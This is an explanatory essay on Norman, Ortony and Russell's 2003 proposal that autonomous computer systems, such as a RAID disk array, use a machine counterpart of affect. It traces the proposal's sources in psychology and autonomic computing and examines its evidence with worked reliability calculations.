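# Norman, Ortony and Russell on Affect in the Design of Autonomous Machines

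## The 2003 paper and the problem it addressed

In *Affect and machine design* (2003), Norman, Ortony and Russell proposed that computers running unattended should have a counterpart of affect, the family of processes by which people and animals judge events as good or bad, safe or dangerous. Such a machine would continually assess its own condition and surroundings, and work more cautiously when the assessment worsened, much as an anxious person does. Norman, Ortony and Russell expected this to help most with problems the machine's designers had not foreseen.

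Don Norman, a cognitive scientist at Northwestern University, took two degrees in electrical engineering before a doctorate in experimental psychology. Many readers know him for *The Design of Everyday Things*, but his work on automation is more relevant here. In 1990 he had argued that the trouble with automated systems was poor feedback rather than too much automation. A system would compensate for a failed component without alerting its operators, who would learn of the problem only when a further failure overwhelmed the system. He was also applying research on emotion to products. In *Emotion & Design*, Norman (2002) wrote that stress makes people less flexible in solving problems, so designers of equipment for stressful work have to take particular care. Andrew Ortony, a psychologist at Northwestern, had co-written *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions*, a classification of emotions widely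 used by AI researchers. Daniel Russell ran a user experience research laboratory at IBM's Almaden Research Center, and had earlier founded similar groups at Xerox PARC and Apple.

The paper began as a talk at IBM's Autonomic Computing Summit, held at the company's T. J. Watson Research Center on 14 and 15 May 2002. Norman, Ortony and Russell had a full draft, *Affect and Machine Design* (2002), by 22 July, and the IBM Systems Journal published the paper in January 2003 (volume 42, pages 38–44).

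### Autonomic computing

The summit was about a programme that IBM had launched the year before. Paul Horn, who headed IBM's research, introduced the idea in a keynote address to the National Academy of Engineers in March 2001. In IBM's *Autonomic Computing*, the manifesto that followed in October, he called complexity the most important challenge facing the computer industry. Some operating environments had grown to more than 30 million lines of code, written by over 4,000 programmers. Hundreds of thousands of computing jobs in the United States were unfilled, and Horn cited estimates that a world with a billion people online would need more than 200 million skilled workers to look after its systems. He thought hiring would not be enough in any case, because the connections between systems now required decisions faster than any person could make them. The staffing figures are a vendor's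 projections, but his argument about speed and interdependence doesn't depend on them.

IBM's answer was to have the systems manage themselves. Kephart and Chess (2003), in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, two researchers at the Watson center, described four aims:

- Self-configuration: components install themselves and fit in with the rest of the system, following policies that state what the administrator wants and leave open how to achieve it.
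- Self-optimisation: the system keeps tuning its own settings. A large database may have hundreds of them, and few people know how to set them well.
- Self-healing: the system finds, diagnoses and repairs local faults in hardware and software. If an upgrade produces errors, for example, it goes back to the old version while it looks for the cause.
- Self-protection: the system defends itself against attacks and against failures that spread from part to part, and uses early reports from its sensors to head them off.

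Kephart and Chess also explained that this would be hard because, as systems grow more varied and connected, their architects can anticipate fewer of the interactions between components and must leave the others for the running system to handle. Horn expected the first healing responses to follow rules written by human experts. Such rules cover only the faults the experts have thought of, and Norman, Ortony and Russell were interested in the faults that experts had not anticipated.

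Horn named the programme after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat, breathing, digestion and body temperature without conscious effort. He hoped customers would one day think about their computers about as often as they think about their hearts. His manifesto comes close to the subject of affect when it describes the fight-or-flight response, in which the autonomic nervous system reacts to a possible danger before the person is aware of it. Adrenaline floods the body, the heart speeds up and the muscles prepare to work, so the conscious mind has to decide only whether to stay or run. But Horn kept emotion out of the programme, writing that the industry did not need "androids programmed to love and laugh" and that emulating human thought was not its main objective.

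Norman, Ortony and Russell followed the biology further than Horn did. In an animal, the bodily alarm comes with an evaluation of what has happened, and this evaluation changes how the animal then thinks and acts. Their proposal also conflicts slightly with Horn's wish to hide complexity, since Norman had long warned about systems that hide their faults. The difference is one of emphasis, because Horn also expected lower-level systems to call on higher ones when they needed help.

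### Evaluating the world and interpreting it

Norman, Ortony and Russell based their argument on a distinction between two kinds of information processing. Cognition interprets, understands and remembers things about the world, while affect evaluates them. When someone hears a crash in the next room and uses cognition to work out that a shelf has fallen, affect has already marked the noise as bad. In their account, the two run in parallel, and an animal needs both to function well.

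Three further terms describe what affect does. Valence is the positive or negative value it gives an event. Arousal is the degree to which a person, animal or system is activated and ready to act, and it can be high when valence is positive (delight) or negative (terror). An interrupt is a signal that breaks into ongoing processing and redirects it. Computer engineers use the same word for the signal that makes a processor suspend one program to handle something else. Affect also has a slower influence, which Norman, Ortony and Russell describe as changing the operating parameters of cognition. After a fright, for example, a person thinks differently for some time. Most of what they wanted for machines depends on this lasting change.

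The line between affect and cognition can be hard to draw. Sloman (2001), in *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion*, observed that some people count surprise as an emotion, whereas Ortony and his co-authors had classed it as a cognitive state in which an expectation has failed. On the definitions above, noticing the failed expectation is cognition, and affect begins with judging the failure welcome or unwelcome.

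Engineers have pursued at least three easily confused projects under the heading of emotional machines. Some build software that recognises its users' emotions, such as frustration in a voice. Others build machines that display emotion. The engineer Rosalind Picard pointed out in *Affective Computing* that this requires no feeling. The Macintosh, for example, had for years shown a smiling face when it started up successfully, and few people thought it was happy. Norman, Ortony and Russell were concerned with the third project, machines that use affect to regulate their own operation. A storage server in a locked room has no user present, but it may still need to change how it operates when its parts begin to fail. Norman and colleagues remarked that much of the research on affective computing, meaning systems that recognise or simulate human affect, did not deal with the architecture of machines.

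Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who works on AI, warned that a programmer can write a component called "emotion", give it variables with names such as "frightened" and "pleased", and then describe the program as if it had those emotions. Norman, Ortony and Russell acknowledged his ideas about architecture as a particular influence. Sloman called such models shallow. He thought them harmless in games and teaching, and had made one himself for his students, but he doubted that they explained anything about animals. The same criticism could apply to a variable called "anxiety" in a server. The name is justified only if the variable changes how the rest of the system operates in some of the ways that anxiety does in an animal, and even then it doesn't imply that the server feels anything.

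### Emotion as an interrupt

The oldest argument that Norman, Ortony and Russell drew on comes from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, Simon (1967) replied to the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had objected that human thinking is bound up with feelings and serves many motives at once, while computer programs had no emotions and seemed to pursue a single goal.

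Simon started by assuming that the brain is a serial processor, able to do only a few things at a time. Such a processor can still serve many goals by putting them in a queue, giving each a fixed share of its time, or looking for actions that satisfy several at once. None of these methods requires emotion, and in a mild environment they are enough. They fail when a need has a deadline, because a goal such as dodging a falling stone can't be left until the goals ahead of it are done.

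Simon concluded that an organism with urgent needs must have an interrupt system. Some processing has to run almost continuously alongside the main task to notice when something urgent has come up, and it must be able to push that task aside, either for good or until the organism has dealt with the emergency. In people, Simon wrote, the interruptions come from sudden events in the environment, from bodily needs such as hunger, and from memories that arouse anxiety. Hunger grows gradually with the hours since the last meal, then abruptly interrupts whatever the person is doing once it crosses a threshold.

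In Simon's theory, this interrupt mechanism is emotion. It also arouses the body and produces feelings, but he largely left those effects aside. He held that interruption usually helps but can do harm. If a stimulus is intense and persistent, it can keep interrupting the response it triggered, so that the organism never reacts in an organised way. A machine designed the same way could fail similarly, with alarms repeatedly interrupting the repair that would silence them.

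Simon stated that his subject was human behaviour, not the capabilities of computers. He also noted that some programs already had simple interrupts, including EPAM, a simulation of rote learning. His argument gives a good reason why any busy system in an unpredictable world needs a way to be interrupted. It gives less support for the lasting change in operation that Norman, Ortony and Russell had in mind, which is what computers mostly lacked.

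In *Why robots will have emotions*, Sloman and Croucher (1981) started from Simon's idea, as Sloman later acknowledged, and moved the emphasis to motives. In their account, emotions come from interactions between motives, beliefs and perceptions. When something satisfies or violates one motive, or seems about to, the result can disturb the processes that other motives have started. Understanding emotions therefore requires studying the architecture of the whole mind. In an online discussion, Sloman (1990) agreed that emotions may emerge from the behaviour a system needs to survive in the real world, and said that he and Croucher had argued to that effect.

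Norman, Ortony and Russell cited Simon, as well as Sloman and Croucher, among those who hold that affect is essential to intelligent behaviour because it changes the priority of goals and generates interrupts. But Sloman and Croucher argued that emotions emerge in an intelligent system, which limits the support they give the 2003 paper. On their account, a robot with many motives in a complicated world will sometimes get into emotional states, whether or not anyone designed it to have them. The psychologists Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) classed both Simon's work and Sloman and Croucher's as "conflict" theories, in which emotions are disturbances that accompany interruptions and clashes between goals. An engineer could accept such a theory and still see no reason to build affect into a machine.

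### Damasio's patients

Norman, Ortony and Russell drew on neurology for evidence that people need affect. In *Descartes' Error*, Damasio (1994) described a patient whose mind had been healthy until disease destroyed a specific part of his brain. The man's knowledge, attention and memory remained intact, his language was flawless, and he could do calculations and work through abstract problems. But he made one bad decision after another in daily life, and the only other marked change was in his ability to experience feelings. Another patient, whom Damasio called Elliot, had been successful in business before he developed a brain tumour and had surgery to remove it. Afterwards he did well on IQ tests but lost his job, his money and his family.

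Damasio's explanation relies on somatic markers, his term for emotional states, rooted in the brain's representation of the body, that make a thought feel urgent or calm. In his favourable *Review of Damasio, Descartes' Error*, the philosopher Dennett (1995) explained that the markers push some thoughts into attention and make others almost unthinkable, so a person need not work through every option. He also described an experiment in which Damasio's team showed slides of sex and violence to patients with frontal damage, who could describe the pictures normally but had none of the usual emotional responses.

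The cases establish that a person can pass standard intelligence tests and still be unable to run their life, and that this failure can occur together with a loss of feeling. They do not establish that the loss of feeling causes the failure. In *Damasio's Error*, Sloman (2009) compared that inference to concluding that a car needs a working horn to start because battery damage both silences the horn and stops the engine from starting. Frontal damage may likewise destroy some mechanism that both emotion and sensible decision-making depend on.

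Sloman states the argument more bluntly than Damasio did. Damasio wrote that a correlation suggested a hypothesis to him, and he reported finding the same pattern in many other patients over two decades. But more patients with damage in the same region do not remove the difficulty, since all of them would lack the shared mechanism. Patients who had lost their feelings but kept their judgement after a different injury, or the reverse, would be more informative.

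Sloman also objected to the theory. Bodily signals seem too crude to carry an emotion such as admiring someone's courage while envying his wealth, and grief can last for years while bodily states come and go. He added that people often settle conflicts between their motives calmly, by applying learned preferences or principles. Calling all preferences emotions would make the claim that decisions need emotions trivial.

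The evidence is even more indirect for machines. A brain lesion can show what human reasoning depends on, but it removes part of a system that evolved as a whole, in which, on Damasio's own account, reasoning grew out of the regulation of the body. A computer has no such history, and its designers may be able to set priorities by other means, including the explicit policies that IBM had in mind. The better argument for Norman, Ortony and Russell is the functional one that a machine with several tasks, limited resources and an unpredictable environment faces some of the pressures that presumably produced affect in animals. Even Sloman partly agreed with them. *Damasio, Descartes, Alarms and Meta-management* (Sloman, 1998) included one or more global "alarm" systems in a design for a human-like agent, and he had arrived at them by asking what such an agent would require.

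### The authors' caveats

Norman and colleagues presented this functional argument as a suspicion. They called their ideas incomplete and the implications for computer design "still quite speculative", and they wrote that the paper, which was meant to start a discussion, "raises many more questions than it answers". The paper relied on a theory of three levels of processing that was still being developed. A fuller version of the theory, Ortony, Norman and Revelle (2003), *Affect and Proto-affect in Effective Functioning*, was still awaiting publication in October 2003.

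Norman made stronger claims in the press than in the paper. In Metropolis' magazine interview *Robots Need Love Too*, he said that machines doing a wide variety of tasks without supervision would need some mechanism very much like human emotional systems. In the Scientific American profile *Why Machines Should Fear*, Gibbs (2004) presented him as arguing that future machines will need emotions to be truly dependable. The draft of the paper ends more mildly, suggesting that designers of computer systems "might profit" from the example of animals.

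## How the Reaction, Routine and Reflection levels work

Norman, Ortony and Russell attributed behaviour to three levels of processing, called Reaction, Routine and Reflection. The levels differ in what information reaches them, how fast they work and how much they can learn. In a 2005 chapter in the book *Who Needs Emotions?*, Ortony and colleagues revised parts of the scheme.

### Reaction

Reaction takes its input directly from the senses, including those that monitor the inside of the body, and sends its output directly to the muscles. It is fast because it only compares what it senses with a limited set of built-in patterns and triggers the matching response. Ortony and colleagues noted that such simple matching often raises false alarms and misses real dangers. In the 2003 paper, this level does not learn and deals only with the current state of the world.

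People automatically treat loud noises, bitter tastes, heights and looming objects as bad, and sweet tastes, warmth and smiling faces as good. Someone who tastes something bitter puckers, pulls back and spits it out without deciding to. Built-in drives can also conflict. Newts mate under water but breathe above it, and when a newt can't adjust its behaviour to serve both needs, the more critical need temporarily suppresses the other.

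The paper's machine examples of the Reaction level are temperature sensors and cliff detectors. A temperature sensor can shut down an overheating processor without any analysis of why it is hot. A cliff detector points downwards from a small robot and stops its wheels at the top of a staircase. Ortony and colleagues classed the robotic vacuum cleaner as a device with only the Reaction level. They suggested settling conflicts between its goals with the roboticist Rodney Brooks's subsumption architecture, which stacks simple behaviours so that one can override another. Norman complained to Metropolis that the $200 robotic vacuum cleaners of the day did not go back to recharge when their batteries ran down.

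### Routine

The Routine level carries out well-learned skills. It receives information from the senses, from the other two levels and from routines already under way, and it controls movement. Most everyday behaviour and much everyday thinking start here, including basic understanding and production of speech. Routine is faster than conscious thought. People are aware of what happens at this level, but the level cannot examine its own operations.

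The Routine level relies on expectations, which build up from experience without anyone having to state them. It can detect when events depart from them and correct small departures, but it can't interpret what a departure means. When a car doesn't respond as expected, an experienced driver corrects it automatically, though perhaps not in the best way. A beginner has no routine for the situation and has to decide consciously what to do, possibly too late.

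A violated expectation produces an interrupt, a primitive form of surprise that is not yet positive or negative. As evidence, Ortony and colleagues cited a study of the amygdala, a brain structure involved in fear. One region of the amygdala responded similarly to fear and surprise, and another responded only to fear.

Norman, Ortony and Russell proposed that machines check programs against the time and resources they normally use. If a job that usually finishes in ten minutes is still running after an hour, or keeps requesting more memory, something may be wrong even though no component has reported an error. The system can detect this by comparing actual with expected progress at checkpoints. This check can catch a fault that nobody described in advance, but it can't identify the fault, and an unusually large but legitimate job would also trigger it.

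The 2005 chapter also places expert systems at this level. These programs apply specialists' knowledge to a narrow field, where they perform well, but they do not monitor their own work.

### Reflection

Reflection has no direct access to the senses or the muscles. It works slowly and consciously on information from the levels below and on its own operations. People use it to explain what has happened to them, make plans, imagine how things might have gone differently, and think about other people's minds.

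Its machine counterpart in the 2003 paper is a system that monitors its own load and stops jobs that are doing harm or are deadlocked. In a deadlock, two jobs each hold something the other needs, such as a file, so neither can continue. Neither job can detect this from its own progress, but a process that oversees both can. Within this scheme, stopping a job is inhibition rather than direct action, because the system is changing its own operations and not anything outside itself.

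Detecting deadlocks is a modest kind of self-examination, and database software was doing it long before 2003. Ortony and colleagues set a higher standard and doubted that any existing machine operated at the Reflection level. Their example was HAL, the fictional computer in the film *2001*, saying that it is afraid, provided that the statement came from considering its own state.

The idea that Reflection lacks direct control comes from earlier work by Norman and the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice. In *Attention to Action* (1980, with a later version in 1986), they asked how people can do several things at once with little conscious control. They supposed that memory holds schemas, each of which specifies the components of a learned action. A schema can be dormant, activated or selected. An activated schema has a numerical strength, which depends on how well the current situation matches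 its triggering conditions, on the person's motives, on the other active schemas and on deliberate attention. Once the strength exceeds a threshold, the schema takes control.

Several schemas may compete for the same hand or the same short-term memory. A mechanism that Norman and Shallice called contention scheduling usually resolves this competition without deliberate thought. A supervisory attentional system intervenes when an action is new, poorly learned, critical or dangerous, or when it needs planning. It biases the competition by changing the strength of the schemas, rather than choosing the action outright or performing it. Norman and Shallice equated will with this use of attention.

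Reflection's bias on Routine can fail to change the outcome, which helps explain why people do things in the heat of the moment that they know are unwise. According to Ortony and colleagues, Routine may act before Reflection has finished its analysis, or Reflection's inhibition may be too weak to stop a response. Strong emotion may also make Reflection hasty, so that it produces a plan that looks logical but turns out badly. A machine built this way would have the same weakness, and its designers would have to decide how strong the inhibition should be.

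### How signals travel between the levels

Affective and cognitive information passes between all three levels. Lower levels can interrupt higher ones: Reaction can interrupt a routine, and an unexpected event during a routine can trigger Reflection. Higher levels can activate or inhibit lower ones. The lower levels also change how Reflection works by redirecting attention and, in animals, by altering brain chemistry. This influence on Reflection continues after the interrupt ends.

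Ortony and colleagues illustrated the sequence with an experience one of them had many years earlier, during a year in a coastal town in tropical Africa. He was driving slowly to the beach across a rough, dried-up river bed, with his windows open, when the car disturbed a huge crocodile. He braked, leaned across the empty passenger seat and frantically rolled up the window on the crocodile's side. Then he closed his own window and drove, shaking, out of the river bed. He realised only then how terrified he had been.

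The October 2003 version of the chapter begins its analysis at the Routine level. The driver ran a routine for stopping the car and then one for closing the window. He had no time to find the best response, which was probably to keep driving, since the crocodile was unlikely to climb through the window of a moving car. Reflection came last, when he reviewed his racing heart and clumsy reactions and recognised the feeling as fear. The University of Rochester's *Affect and Protoaffect*, a lecture summary of the published chapter, presents the story as an example of all three levels acting in order. On that reading, Reaction would first have registered the sudden danger, started the bodily alarm and interrupted the driving.

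The order can be reversed, with Reflection starting the response. Someone who learns that they have lost a fortune may first think about how it happened and who was to blame, and become angry only as a result. Ortony and colleagues therefore argued that whether emotion comes before or after action depends on which level starts the response. William James had claimed in 1884 that people are afraid because they tremble. Ortony and colleagues thought he was right when a lower level starts the response and wrong when Reflection does. The crocodile story makes the theory easier to follow but can't test it, because it is one man's memory, interpreted by the people who proposed the theory.

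### Affect and the breadth of attention

Norman, Ortony and Russell held that affect changes the style of thinking as well as its subject. Negative affect with high arousal makes processing narrower and deeper, so an anxious person concentrates on one problem and pursues it. Positive affect broadens processing and makes people more open to new ideas. For this they cited Ashby, Isen and Turken (1999), a theoretical paper that attributes the flexible thinking of people in a good mood to increased dopamine in the brain.

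Experiments had given some support to the idea that positive affect broadens thinking. *Local Attentional Bias Increases Approach Motivation* (Gable, 2010) reviews studies in which people who had received a small gift or watched a comedy grouped things into broader categories and made more unusual word associations. Gasper and Clore asked people to recall a happy, sad or neutral event and then judge which of two figures was more like a third. One figure matched it in overall shape and the other in its small parts. People who had recalled happy events relied more on overall shape than those who had recalled sad ones, but did no differently from those who had recalled neutral ones, so the result is only weak evidence that positive affect has a broadening effect.

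Gable and his supervisor, Eddie Harmon-Jones, suspected that the earlier studies had examined only one sort of positive affect. Amusement and contentment are pleasant but involve little urge to act. Desire is pleasant and involves a strong urge to approach something. They proposed that this urge, which they called motivational intensity, determines the breadth of attention whether the affect is positive or negative. Their four experiments, published in 2008, tested the positive side:

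- Forty-two students watched a film of either funny cats or desserts and then did the figure-matching task. The cats group relied more on overall shape, but the difference (t = 1.95) falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.
- Thirty-two students saw pictures of desserts and of rocks. After each picture they had to find a T or an H in a display where small letters formed a large one. People usually find the large letter faster, as these students did after seeing rocks. After desserts the advantage disappeared. The effect was very large (partial eta squared 0.53).
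- With 239 students, using desserts or baby animals, the appealing pictures reversed the advantage, so that students found small letters faster than large ones. Those with a stronger general tendency to pursue rewards were slower to find the large letters, though the relationship was slight (partial r = 0.17).
- Forty-nine women saw desserts or neutral objects, and some of the dessert group expected to be able to take the desserts afterwards. Attention was narrowest in that group and broadest in the neutral group. The statistical test mainly compared the neutral group with both dessert groups, so it says little about whether the expectation itself mattered.

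The account also seemed to hold for negative affect. Harmon-Jones, Gable and Price (2012), in *The influence of affective states varying in motivational intensity on cognitive scope*, reported that disgusting pictures narrowed attention and sad ones broadened it. They also found that pedalling an exercise bike raised people's heart rates without changing the breadth of their attention, which is a problem for any theory in which arousal narrows attention. But their evidence that disgust was more motivating than sadness was that people rated the disgusting pictures as more arousing, so the experiments separate arousal from motivation less cleanly than the bicycle result suggests.

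Attempts to repeat the work have given conflicting results. Domachowska and colleagues (2016), in *Approach-motivated positive affect reduces breadth of attention*, reproduced the narrowing with the original pictures of desserts and rocks and with a new set. Goodhew, Denniston and colleagues (2025), in *A registered conceptual replication and extension of Gable and Harmon-Jones (2008)*, did not reproduce it. They pointed out that people find desserts both more pleasant and more enticing than rocks, so either quality could be responsible. Dessert pictures also tend to show one object and rock pictures many, which alone might affect attention.

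Goodhew's team fixed their analysis plan before collecting data, controlled how many objects the pictures showed, and analysed results from 204 people. Participants rated the desserts as more pleasant than the rocks, at 1.59 against 0.07 on a scale from −4 to 4. They also reported a stronger urge to approach or avoid the desserts, at 2.27 against 1.75 on a scale from 0 to 4. But the desserts did not narrow attention, and neither rating predicted how broad it was. The difference in urge was fairly small and the experiment ran online, so stronger motives might still affect attention. A 2014 experiment by Liu and others, which Goodhew's team said had properly matched the pleasantness of its pictures, did find that motivation narrowed attention.

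Both theories predict that anxiety narrows attention, because it is unpleasant and brings a strong urge to avoid something. They disagree about eagerness, which should broaden attention if valence matters most and narrow it if motivational intensity does. Broadening also has a drawback, since in *Positive Affect and Cognitive Control* positive affect with little urge to approach made people more flexible but easier to distract.

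There is less evidence for deeper processing, because the letter and figure tasks measure only breadth. The 2005 chapter suggests that strong emotion can make Reflection shallower. An engineer can program a machine to search more narrowly under threat whether or not people do, but if the human evidence is uncertain, the engineer needs separate evidence that narrowing helps the machine.

### How the 2005 chapter changed the levels

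In the 2003 paper, every level has both affect and cognition. In a later chapter, Ortony and colleagues removed cognition from the lowest level because they argued that cognition is concerned with meaning and reflexes involve no interpretation. They also added motivation and behaviour to the model. At the lowest level, these are so closely tied to affect that they treat all three as views of one event. When a baby spits out something bitter, this level contains only a negative value, an urge to expel the food and the spitting, though an observer may say that the baby dislikes it.

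| | Reactive | Routine | Reflective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Habituation, some classical conditioning | Operant and some classical conditioning, reasoning from past cases | Concepts, analogies, metaphors, counterfactual reasoning |
| Time | The present, a primitive record of the past | Past and present, a primitive idea of the future | Past, present, future and hypothetical situations |
| Affect | Proto-affect | Primitive emotions | Full emotions |
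| Motivation | Drives that end when their cue disappears | Urges that last until the animal satisfies them | Goals, plans and standards |

Habituation is the fading of a response to something that keeps happening, and classical conditioning is learning that one event signals another. Operant conditioning is learning from the consequences of one's own actions. Without any learning at the lowest level, a sensor would raise the same alarm at a harmless vibration every day. A sensor that habituated would gradually stop, but it might also stop responding to a vibration that was slowly becoming dangerous.

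Proto-affect is a positive or negative value. Primitive emotions add time, which gives four possibilities: feeling good about something good or bad about something bad, whether it is happening now or may happen later. Full emotions arise when Reflection interprets these feelings. For example, someone who fears a bad outcome may later feel good because it did not happen or bad because it did. Without the lower levels, Reflection can produce only what the chapter calls "cold, rational anger". The state that Norman, Ortony and Russell wanted a failing disk array to have is closest to a primitive emotion, because it is a negative evaluation of something that may happen.

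The chapter attributes personality to how the levels are set, such as how sensitive they are and how strongly they respond. An extravert, for example, typically has high positive affect and a strong tendency to approach things. Ortony and colleagues called many of their decisions about which level performs which function speculative, and hoped future research would test some of them. The levels also correspond only loosely to parts of the brain. In the University of Rochester summary, the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, serve both the Reactive and the Routine levels.

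### Other names and other layers

Norman renamed the levels in *Emotional Design* (2004), his book about why people like or dislike products. Reaction became "visceral", Routine became "behavioral" and Reflection became "reflective". In his interview with Metropolis, he applied them to a Motorola headset for American football coaches. At the visceral level, the headset had to at least not be ugly. At the behavioral level, it had to survive terrible weather and angry coaches throwing it to the ground. At the reflective level, it had to advertise Motorola and suit the coaches' image of themselves, so it couldn't look dainty.

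The levels assigned to some emotions changed along with the names. Norman told Metropolis that relief, gratitude, anger and frustration arise at the behavioral level when an expectation succeeds or fails. But the 2005 chapter treats relief and anger as full emotions, which need Reflection. The name "behavioral" is also confusing when read alongside the chapter, because all three of the chapter's levels involve behaviour.

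The levels also differ from the three layers in Sloman's designs for a human-like mind, a distinction made in a note in the 2003 paper. Sloman's reactive layer responds without comparing alternatives. His deliberative layer considers possible actions before choosing one, and his meta-management layer monitors and redirects the system's own thinking. The 2005 chapter puts both planning and self-monitoring in Reflection, which therefore covers much of Sloman's upper two layers. A practised skill belongs to Routine, but Sloman could count it as reactive if it runs without comparing alternatives. A chess program that compares thousands of moves but can't examine its own reasoning is clearly deliberative in Sloman's scheme. It is harder to place among the three levels, because it plans as Reflection does but has no more self-awareness than Routine.

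## The disk array that becomes anxious

The main example in the 2003 paper is a RAID, a redundant array of independent disks, which keeps data available when a disk fails. In a common design, RAID-5, the array stores an extra parity bit for each group of bits spread across the disks, which makes the total number of 1s even. If three disks hold 1, 0 and 1, the parity bit is 0. If the second disk fails, the array can work out that its bit was 0, because a 1 would make the total odd. If two bits in a group are missing, the array can't work them out from the parity bit.

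An array with one failed disk keeps working, but it has no protection left until someone replaces the disk and the array rebuilds its contents. Norman, Ortony and Russell started from a case in which the operator removes a healthy disk by mistake, and the array, now two disks short, loses its data.

### How often people botch the repair

The evidence came from Aaron Brown and David Patterson, computer scientists at Berkeley. Brown's *Towards Availability and Maintainability Benchmarks* (2001) describes in detail experiments in which five people repaired RAID systems. The five were a trained system administrator, three graduate students and a professor of computer science. All belonged to the research group that ran the study, though none had helped design the experiments. They received training and a step-by-step guide they could keep beside them.

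Each participant looked after an array of four simulated disks and a spare, so no real data were at risk. After a random delay of one to five minutes a disk failed, and the participant had to notice the failure and replace the disk. This went on for up to 45 minutes, and then the participant moved to another operating system. One person missed the Solaris trials because the equipment broke down.

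| | Windows 2000 | Solaris 7 | Red Hat Linux 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs attempted | 35 | 33 | 31 |
| Errors that would have lost data | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| All errors, including software anomalies | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| Average of participants' fastest repairs | 70 seconds | 45 seconds | 60 seconds |

The fatal error on Windows happened because the screen numbered the disks from 1 and the hardware numbered them from 0, so the participant pulled the wrong one. Linux hid the physical disk numbers behind two layers of other names. Solaris included them in the names on the screen, which made pulling the wrong disk very unlikely, but its typed commands let people skip steps or do them in the wrong order. Practice helped on Windows, where all the errors came in the first two rounds, but a participant using Linux still made a fatal error in the sixth.

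There were only four fatal errors in 99 repairs, so chance could explain the differences between the systems. The differences in repair time were not statistically significant either. The overall rate is also hard to apply to a working data centre, where professional operators have more practice but may work under more pressure. In *Coping with Human Error*, Brown pointed out that his participants had no alarms or angry customers. In *Embracing Failure*, Brown and Patterson (2001) cited psychological research that put human error rates in stressful situations between 10% and 100%.

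Given the causes of the errors, an obvious remedy is to show operators clearly which disk has failed. Norman, Ortony and Russell rated a better operator interface highly. According to Brown, makers of expensive arrays had often gone further and built in locks that stop anyone from removing a working disk. Machine anxiety has to add something to these simpler measures.

### What anxiety would change

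In the proposal, a disk failure raises the array's level of anxiety. A memory of earlier repairs that went wrong raises it further, because the repair is also a danger. The higher level then changes the system's policy. The system might save checkpoints to a remote machine more often, run a parallel "shadow" copy of the work, postpone critical jobs or rebuild the array. Most of these measures would reduce the damage if an operator pulled the wrong disk, but would not prevent the mistake.

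The example uses at least two of the three levels. Reaction can detect a failed disk, while the expectation that a repair may go badly belongs to Routine.

RAID systems already differed in how cautious they were, but each had a fixed policy. Manufacturers had not documented these policies, so Brown worked them out by injecting faults. He described Linux as "paranoid" about transient errors, meaning it was quick to treat a passing glitch as a disk failure. Solaris tolerated nearly all such glitches. After a real failure, Linux gave priority to running applications and rebuilt the array slowly, while Solaris rebuilt it fast even if the applications suffered. A slow rebuild leaves the array unprotected for longer, which may be acceptable at a site where repairs go smoothly but a bad choice where the last two repairs went wrong. An anxious array could move between such policies as its circumstances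 changed.

### A worked illustration

A simple model of repair errors gives an idea of how much this caution might be worth. Mann, Anderson and Rychlik (2012), in *On the Reliability of RAID Systems*, assumed that each disk fails at a constant rate λ and that operators service a damaged array at a constant rate μ. With probability p, the operator disables a healthy disk and leaves the failed one unrepaired. If an array of T disks has already lost one, the chance that it loses another before a successful repair is

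P = ((T − 1)λ + μp) / ((T − 1)λ + μ)

The numbers in this example are illustrative. An array has 8 disks with single parity, each disk fails 0.02 times a year on average, and the repair rate is 365 a year, so a repair takes a day on average. If operators never make mistakes, P is 0.14 / 365.14, or about 0.04%. If 1% of repairs disable another disk, P is 3.79 / 365.14, or about 1.04%. That is 27 times as high, and nearly all of the risk comes from operators' mistakes during repairs.

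A company with a thousand such arrays would have about 160 disk failures a year. If its operators never made mistakes, a double loss would happen about once every 16 years, but with the 1% error rate there would be about five every three years.

The formula also shows why a memory of past repairs could be useful. If one repair in ten goes wrong, roughly the rate of fatal errors in the Linux trials, P rises to about 10%. An array with several botched repairs on record is more likely to be at a site with such a high error rate, so it has good reason to be more cautious after the next disk failure.

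More frequent checkpoints do not change P, but they reduce the amount of work lost. If data loss can happen at any moment, the average loss is 12 hours of work with daily checkpoints and half an hour with hourly ones. Only about one repair in 100 ends in data loss, so hourly checkpoints save an average of about seven minutes of work per disk failure. Each array would spend about four hours a year with a disk missing, so making hourly checkpoints only during those hours would add only about four checkpoints a year. Making them hourly all year would add about 8,400, nearly all while the array could still survive the loss of a disk.

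It makes sense for the array's caution to depend on its condition, but here a programmer could get the same saving with a rule that starts hourly checkpoints whenever a disk fails. An anxiety level would need to do more, for example by combining several signs of trouble that no single rule covers.

### Other protections against a bad repair

Mann and colleagues favoured more redundancy. In their calculations, even a small chance of a botched repair made an array less reliable by several orders of magnitude, and they advised designers who had overlooked such errors to add at least one more check disk. Suppose two of the eight disks in the illustration's array held check data instead of one. The array would then survive one botched repair, and the chance of data loss after a disk failure would fall to about 0.01%, lower than with single parity and perfect operators. The owner would lose one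 disk's worth of storage all the time, not only when something is wrong.

The illustration also treats a wrongly removed disk as lost, though often it isn't. Kishani, Eftekhari and Asadi (2018), in *Evaluating Impact of Human Errors on the Availability of Data Storage Systems*, noted that an operator who discovers the mistake can put the disk back without losing data. They therefore treated a wrong replacement mainly as a cause of downtime. In their simulations and mathematical models, which assumed that the data had a backup, ignoring human error understated downtime by a factor of up to 263.

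Mirroring, which keeps two full copies of the data, was the most available of three designs when operators made no mistakes, but slightly less available than RAID-5 when they made one mistake in a thousand. Mirroring needs more disks to store the same amount of data, so operators have more replacements to get wrong. These results depend on the error rates Kishani and colleagues assumed, which they took from fields such as spaceflight, air traffic control and nuclear power.

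They also modelled a policy that resembles the caution of an anxious array. As soon as a disk fails, the array rebuilds its contents on a spare, and operators may not replace anything until the rebuild is complete. When operators made one mistake in every hundred replacements, this policy improved availability by two orders of magnitude. It needs a spare disk and a fixed rule, but no anxiety level.

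Brown and Patterson concluded from the record of human error that systems should recover from mistakes as well as try to prevent them. They built an email server that could undo an operator's error. The server kept an old saved state and a log of everything that had happened since. To undo a mistake, it went back to the saved state and replayed the log without the mistake. Brown reported that in user studies this lost significantly less data than ordinary backups. Replaying the log can have odd results. For example, a message that someone has already read may disappear, and the server then has to send an explanation. But this method preserves the work done since the last saved state, whereas saving more often only reduces how much work can be lost.

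### Keeping the operator informed

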